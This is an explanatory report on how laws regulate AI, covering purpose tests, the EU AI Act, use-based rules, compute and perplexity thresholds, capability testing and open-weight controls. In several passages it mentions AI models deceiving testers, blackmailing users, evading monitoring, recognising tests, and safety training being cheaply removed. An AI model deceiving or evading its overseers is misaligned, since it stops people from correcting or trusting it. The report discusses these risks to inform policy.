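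The maker's purpose still determines whether a model is illegal after it changes hands. Anyone who downloads one of these models commits an offence by possessing it, whatever they intend to do with it, unless they have a defence, such as proving that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Two models could share an architecture and have nearly identical weights, yet one would be illegal to possess because of why its weights were changed. The rule also covers researchers who want to study such models, so the act lets ministers permit approved organisations to hold them for testing.

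The act became law in April 2026, but the government has to bring most of it into force separately. Only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. On 25 August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence and its counterparts for Scotland and Northern Ireland as not in force.

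Parliament also created a related offence for "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Companies as well as individuals can commit both offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on the nudification offence. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the European Parliament and the Council similarly agreed, provisionally, in June to make designing or adapting AI systems specifically to produce abuse images a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

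### What a design test catches and misses

A purpose test works well on tools with a single use. A model fine-tuned on abuse imagery has no innocent explanation, and the training data, the file's description and the forum where the seller advertised it are all evidence of its purpose. The police can therefore act before a buyer has generated any images, which no rule about use would allow.

The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" when offenders misuse their models. The act contains no exemption for developers as such. The promise depends on the words "for use for", since a company that builds a general image model does not build it to make abuse images. But Daniel Jackson, a criminal solicitor quoted by Mondaq, points out that many models can produce both lawful and illegal material, and he expects the distinction between legitimate and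 criminal systems to blur as the technology develops.

In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women in photographs and make sexualised images of children. Grok is a general model. To convict its developer of making an abuse-image generator, a prosecutor would have to show that the company built or adapted it to make such images. It would not be enough to show that the company could have prevented or should have expected them.

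A purpose test also misses carelessness in general. A developer might fail to remove illegal images from its training data, or skip tests that would have revealed what its model could draw, without wanting the model to produce such images. A purpose test is even less able to cover honest mistakes, which matter most to people who worry about AI escaping human control. For example, a company might train a model to be helpful and get one that deceives its testers. A law meant to prevent this has to set a standard of care or require particular precautions, and apply them to well-meaning developers too.

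### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Criminal courts infer a purpose that the defendant would rather hide, whereas product law mostly relies on the purpose that the maker states. For example, EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and officials judge that intent from the label, instructions and advertising. The maker then has to show that the software is safe for that purpose. This works fairly well because a company can hardly sell a diagnostic tool without describing it as one.

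The Commission used the same idea in its draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft defined a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intended, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system counted as high-risk mainly if this purpose appeared on a list of sensitive ones, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit. The provider then had to manage the risks, check the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The provider also had to consider foreseeable misuse, but only if the intended purpose had already made the system high-risk.

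In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A provider could not honestly name a single purpose for such a system, and the draft had no good way to handle that. If regulators decided that a general model had no listed purpose, its developer would have no obligations, even if many banks and schools built products on it. If they counted every purpose the model could serve, every general model would be high-risk, even one used mostly for harmless tasks such as writing birthday poems.

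In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed a compromise. High-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, unless the provider excluded all such uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Any provider of a popular general model has reason to expect misuse, so under a strict reading none of them could use the exemption. A looser reading would let a developer escape the duties by adding a sentence to its instructions, without any change to the model or how customers used it.

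Shifting the duties to customers also causes problems. Under the final act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. In a collection of legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues repeat Boine and Rolnick's example of a teacher who decides to evaluate pupils with a language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have to do a provider's risk management and paperwork. Neither has seen the training data. The developer knows the model far better but can't foresee every use, and if it tuned a separate version for each one, it would no longer be selling a general-purpose model.

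An announced purpose is a good test when the same company chooses the use, understands the product well enough to make it safe for that use, and must name the use to sell the product. With general models, the developer understands the product but the customer chooses the use, and the product is worth more if nobody limits what it is for.

The final act, which entered into force in August 2024, keeps intended purpose as the test for AI systems and adds separate duties for the general-purpose models inside them. It defines such a model by its abilities, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider sells it. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the Parliament wanted disclosures about all foundation models, the Council preferred a code of conduct because it feared for young European companies, and the Commission proposed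 a tiered approach, which prevailed.

Providers of general-purpose models must generally document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. These duties apply in full to open-source models. Saying that the model was built for a harmless purpose does not exempt a provider from any of these duties.

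### The case for regulating use

Another response to the failure of intended purpose is to regulate what people do with models and leave developers alone. Matt Perault makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, Perault writes, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how factories make hammers. US law likewise puts no duties on the protocols behind websites and email, but it holds people responsible for crimes they commit with them. Fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI, so Perault would rather train prosecutors to bring those cases. Perault also thinks that rules on development favour large companies over start-ups, because large companies can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance. In *IEEE Spectrum*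 in February 2026, John deVadoss also argued for regulating uses instead of models.

Governments regulate how companies make cars, medicines and explosives because preventing an accident is better than punishing someone afterwards. They leave hammers alone because one hammer can do only limited harm and everybody understands how. People who want rules for AI developers think that some models are more like explosives, and anyone who compares a model to a hammer is assuming, without argument, that they are wrong. Perault's point about start-ups is better, although a law can deal with much of it by exempting small companies.

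Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Task-specific systems are trained to make one kind of prediction, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. Systems that score tenants, borrowers and job applicants raise much the same worries about fairness and unexplained decisions, so one law can sensibly cover them all. The dangers of a general-purpose model vary with its use. The same model can rewrite a children's story with unsuitable content, draft a contract with invented facts or debug a program with insecure code. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size. Rules on the model can address little else, so they cover many uses but deal with each one superficially.

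General models are hard to test for the same reason. An evaluator can check a tenant-scoring system against tenants whose payment records are known, but a general model has no single task to check, and its behaviour changes with its prompts, fine-tuning and surrounding software. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that a developer can learn much about real harm by examining the model before release.

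They also warn that companies design around technical definitions. EU rules on genetically modified crops applied to one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be at least as risky. An AI developer could also change its methods to stay outside a definition, whereas a law against discriminatory hiring applies whatever method is used.

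Yet Wang and colleagues accept technical rules on models as a last resort. They set three conditions: rules on uses and effects must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. They acknowledge that punishing people afterwards may be inadequate when the damage is catastrophic or irreversible. This is a large concession, because most frontier safety laws are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Their argument is strong for hiring and lending but much weaker for models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

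Supporters of use-based rules also want different things. In May 2024 Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, separated rules on the use of AI from rules on conduct. A conduct rule forbids an act such as fraud whether or not AI is involved, while a use rule can forbid doing something with AI that is lawful without it. Ball's example was the AI Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A teacher may still lawfully judge a pupil's mood from their face. OpenAI had just shown GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera, and Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European schools.

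The ban covers both putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and the use itself, so it combines intent and use. OpenAI would probably comply, because ChatGPT is not offered for that specific purpose, while a school that pointed the camera at its pupils would not. The machine could reasonably be treated differently from a teacher, because a teacher cannot watch thirty faces all day and keep a record. But Ball is right that the list of such bans could grow very long. Perault's hammer example supports rules on conduct, which add nothing new for AI.

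### The Texas job advert

A year later Ball went further and, with Ramakrishnan, rejected use-based rules as the main way to deal with frontier AI, partly because dangers can arise during training. If a model learns to deceive people at that stage, its users will seldom be able to detect this or do anything about it. It also makes little sense to place a duty on users if the worry is that the model will blackmail them. Ball and Ramakrishnan granted that a use-based law could cover some risks inside a company, such as a developer letting its own model trade on financial markets. But legislators would have to list the dangerous uses in advance, and few can predict what people will do with a technology that keeps acquiring new abilities.

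They also object that use-based rules are often more burdensome than the rules on developers they are supposed to replace. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services and opportunities, including loans, insurance and jobs. The bill defined a decision broadly enough to include small choices made on the way to the final one.

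Suppose an employer posts a vacancy on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the post, and so affects who applies. Under the bill, the employer might have had to write an impact assessment for its use of social media. Asking a chatbot to help with the job description might have had the same result. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that judges might have dismissed these readings as absurd, but employers would have had to count on it. (They make the employer a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small. The example works just as well with a supermarket chain.)

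Many companies would also have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that even researchers find hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some would have given up on AI and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that general-purpose technologies bring benefits when people throughout an economy experiment with them. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

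The job advert example is mostly evidence of bad drafting, since a narrower definition of "decision" would have avoided the problem. The objection about training is harder to answer, however carefully legislators define a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large developers as companies, an approach called entity-based regulation.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a use-based law and then replaced it before it took effect. Its AI Act of May 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes it as a broad governance framework. The act would have required companies to carry out impact assessments and placed them under a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists that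 duty among the parts that legislators later dropped.

The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge went ahead. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

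The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the areas that count: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A company that uses such a system must tell people so when they deal with it. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. People can correct false data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

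Developers have to give their customers technical documents that state the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to build it. The stated uses inform the customer, but whether the law applies depends on what the system does in a real decision. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law simply by leaving hiring out of its marketing material.

The replacement also answers much of the objection to the Texas bill. Even if a court decided that a social media post was part of a hiring decision, the employer would have to give applicants notices, explanations and a human review, but would not have to do an impact assessment. However, the new law covers many companies that the 2024 act would have exempted, because it drops conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI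 Law* (2026).

Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, so nobody knows what the act would have cost or prevented, though opponents of use-based rules can cite the change as a retreat. Politics also played a part in the change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links it to general worries about overregulation, which also showed in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own act. The replacement is still a use-based law, with lighter duties and a tighter definition. It may work well for a rejected job applicant, but it has no duties aimed at a model that can help someone design a pathogen, because such help is not a decision about anybody's job, loan or lease.

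## Training compute as the legal test, 2022 to 2026

Rules on purpose and use could not single out the general models that worried legislators. They needed a test that a developer could apply before anyone had found a use for the model, and ideally before it existed. The White House, the EU and California's legislature all chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

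Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers used training compute as a proxy. The operations in a training run can be counted, and bigger runs had usually produced more capable models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that prediction errors fell in a regular way as compute grew, provided the developer split that compute sensibly between a larger network and more data.

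### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: operations ≈ 6 × N × D. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

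Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25, operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26.

An auditor can check the answer against the hardware. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would need about 69 days for this run, and the electricity bills and server logs should agree. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. A count of all the parameters, which is simpler, also ignores how much data the model was trained on. (China's draft of October 2026 nevertheless uses a parameter test.)

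### What each threshold triggered

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition covered large general models that were very good, or could easily be made very good, at dangerous tasks such as helping amateurs build biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A company can't tell whether a model fits this definition until it has tested the model. The order therefore added a second definition, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

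Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Separately, owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report the clusters' locations. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

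The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the act presumes systemic risk and adds the duties described earlier. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its data, benchmark results, number of users and other criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that exceeding the threshold was both necessary and sufficient under the American placeholder but is only sufficient under the EU act.

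Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, this means more than 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25. The rule spares thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for their own customers. It also misses some of the modifications that matter most for safety, because these can be cheap. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

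California's SB 1047 attached the heaviest duties to its compute threshold. A developer whose model crossed it would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The version of the bill that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After complaints that this would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the training run cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations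 and cost more than $10 million.

Replacing "or" with "and" reversed the effect of the second test. As training methods improved, the May version would have still covered capable models trained with less compute. The final version would have exempted more models as chips got cheaper. Suppose an hour on one of the chips above costs $2. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million, and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million and the bill no longer applies, even though the model is no safer.

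Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

### The case for the test

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins. This is a large advantage over any test of what a model can do, which can't be run until the model exists. By then, the company may already be using the model internally. Compute is also a single number that engineers calculate anyway. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, compute tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the size of the data set, and is difficult to manipulate.

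At $2 a chip-hour, training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs at least $100 million, so a university department or a start-up with ten staff knows it is exempt without asking a lawyer. This answers much of the complaint that safety rules favour large companies. An American court might also view the test favourably, because a count of operations does not depend on the content of a model's output.

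The test's weakness is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. A large model may be harmless, and a small one may be dangerous because of its training data, which is why Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Some such errors are tolerable if the test only decides which companies must write a report, but they are harder to accept if it decides who may release a model.

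### What o1 changed

On 12 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Until then, most gains in language models had come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. OpenAI built o1 by adding much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers.

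OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more compute spent answering each question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The three o1 results come from the same weights, so the training compute was identical.

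Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since the parameters don't have to be adjusted. If the example model wrote 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 50,000 tokens long, it would use 4 × 10^19 operations. That is less than a millionth of its training compute, and none of the thresholds includes it. A user who pays for many attempts at a hard question can therefore get better results from a model than its developer saw when testing it with a small budget.

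Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, a few months before o1, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so most of the progress must have come from later stages.

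A compute threshold can still be useful, and a law can count reinforcement learning along with pretraining, as SB 53 does. But the relationship that justified the test in 2022 concerned pretraining, and a given number of operations is now a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### Which operations count

The most awkward accounting question is whether to count the computing power used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the example model writes 20 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a smaller model with 40 billion active parameters. Training the smaller model takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU line. Generating the tokens took another 1.6 × 10^25, which brings the total to 2.1 × 10^25, over twice the line. The recitals to the EU act, which explain how to read it, include the generation of synthetic data in the total. The American placeholder referred to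 the computing power a model was "trained using", which could be read to include or exclude it.

Failed runs are another difficulty. If engineers get halfway through training the example model, find a fault in the data and start again, their chips do 7.2 × 10^25 operations in total, of which 4.8 × 10^25 go into the finished weights. A rule about models should probably leave out the failed run, but a rule about companies might reasonably count it because the engineers learned something from it.

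A developer could also train ten models at 9 × 10^24 operations each, give each one a speciality and have them check each other's work. Training the whole system would take 9 × 10^25 operations, but no single model would reach even the EU's threshold.

Counting the compute for everything a company does would remove most of these puzzles. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, however it divides the work between models. The simplest definition would include all of the company's work, but Westover and Sheffield want to exclude some so that companies can still use compute freely for safety research and serve outside users. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies avoid the limit by relabelling capability research.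 That seems right, because a company near its limit would have a strong incentive to describe its experiments as safety work. Excluding some work does, however, replace a calculation that an engineer can do in advance with a classification that someone has to check.

### How fast the lines erode

Even perfect accounting would not stop the thresholds from going out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute through better architectures, cleaner data and improved training recipes. This algorithmic efficiency grows with know-how. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it improves about sixfold a year. In 2024, Ho and other colleagues had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a slower improvement of a little under threefold a year.

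This is what the two rates do to the example model, assuming that its capability stays the same and only the methods improve:

| Years later | Compute needed, halving every 8 months | Compute needed, sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

A developer can match the model without crossing either threshold after one year at the sixfold rate, or after about 18 months at the slower rate. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a capability that once took 10^26 operations falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

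No single yearly rate of efficiency gain applies to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A small laboratory may therefore gain much less than the headline rate suggests. This does little to help regulators, because the legal thresholds apply to large training runs, where the gains are greatest. Also, only developers who know the new methods benefit from them.

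### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. These models included some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

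Outside estimates had generally been much higher. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would monitor every large computing cluster but let researchers publish their methods freely. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, a government could train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Another forum user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require; Kaplan's disclosure doesn't show how much that is.

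A single training run above 10^26 FLOPs is enough to bring a developer under SB 53, so Anthropic may still be covered. But a law that attaches duties to individual models would not cover most of the company's releases. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew this conclusion, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. He said that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently.

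David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the training compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

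Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken the second point, because several frontier models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks's first point holds up better. At $2 a chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 could exempt such companies, but it would also exempt a start-up whose model was dangerous.

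### Moving the line

All three sets of rules let officials adjust the numbers. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have set new compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

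An agency with this power still has to decide which way to move the threshold. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it must lower the threshold as methods improve. At a sixfold yearly gain, the EU would have to go from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. A run of that size costs about $390,000 at the same chip price, so the duties would reach small companies and university groups. To watch whichever companies are the first to reach new abilities, the agency can leave the threshold where it is, or even raise it as the largest training runs grow, but older abilities then spread without any oversight.

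A compute threshold suits the second aim much better, since the first developer to reach a new ability usually spends the most on it. But that aim only makes sense if the first year or so of warning is useful, for example because hospitals, software companies or governments use the time to prepare. Legislators have seldom said which aim they have.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure in November 2026, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both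 mean better predictions.

Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, or a probability of 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

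Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This would be much stricter than the earlier thresholds, which companies could cross if they accepted certain duties. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea". *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), on the Argentine site Infobae, points out that the proposal has no number, deadline or referee.

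Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss accounts for better training methods. A model that reached a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the usual compute would still hit the limit, so a regulator wouldn't have to guess how fast efficiency is improving.

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and raised three objections to using loss as the limit. The first is that, as with o1, models with almost the same loss can differ in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

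Kaplan's second objection, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 explains it in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Compute is harder to manipulate, because a company that wants to report fewer operations has to find a way to train with fewer or hide its chips.

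The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this in his post, writing that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and that laboratories measure perplexity on different data. He never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based only on loss, but a much weaker one against using loss as one of several measures.

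### Testing capability directly

Kaplan would combine a capability score, taken after all training is finished, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants federal law to focus on capability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a proposal for mandatory tests, after which a regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous. The article reports that Amodei considered a cap on compute for improving AI, but prefers to forbid training or deploying models beyond capability levels chosen by the regulator unless they have matching safeguards.

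Capability tests come closest to what legislators care about, and they remain valid as training becomes more efficient, but they are the hardest to carry out. The title of a November 2026 post by the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the problem fairly well. Benchmarks that distinguish between models of one generation are too easy for the next. Results depend on how much effort the tester puts into prompting and tools, as the 1,000 attempts by o1 illustrate. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. A company whose model would be banned above a certain score also has a reason to put less effort into testing it.

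A law can use compute and capability together, requiring a model to meet both tests or just one. Requiring both protects small developers, as in the final SB 1047, while requiring either one catches efficient models, as in the bill's May version and, roughly, in the EU act. A sensible law would set a fairly low compute threshold that triggers only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and running agreed tests, and would base heavier duties on the results. The threshold would not have to be exactly right, because a developer wrongly caught by it would lose a few weeks to testing.

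This arrangement still relies on developers for the test results, and the most capable models may never be released. Kaplan therefore proposes placing independent auditors inside the laboratories, where they could check the scores of unreleased models.

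## Controls on model weights, 2023 to 2026

Compute thresholds help a government decide which models to worry about. Its options for controlling a model's weights then depend mostly on who already has a copy. While the only copies are on a company's servers, a government can require the company to guard them or forbid it to send them abroad. Once someone has put the weights online, both kinds of rule come too late to stop them from spreading.

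### The LLaMA leak and the case for waiting

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. Meta had relied on a licence agreement, which did little to restrict people who had never signed it. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

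In an October 2023 order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, what to do about widely available weights. One option in the *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report was to require developers to get a government agency's approval before releasing weights. Supporters of restrictions argued that holding back models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design. They also thought restrictions could keep rival countries from building on advanced American models.

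NTIA advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. It assessed how much danger they added beyond that from closed models, search engines and textbooks, and found too little evidence to justify a limit. It said the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Waiting for evidence of danger before restricting a model's weights is risky, because nobody can recall them once they are published. If the model then turns out to be dangerous, the finding can only help with later models. A government can get some warning by testing closed models, because open models usually reach the same level of capability some months later.

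### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give a longer gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months before it.

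The gap between Chinese and American models may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on a broad index of benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scores 65. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find it harder to train on the answers of American models.

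All of these estimates compare released models, so they leave out models that the leading companies keep for their own use. They suggest that a government that spots a dangerous ability in a new closed model has three to nine months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That is enough time to fix some software but probably not to change a law.

### Guarding weights against theft

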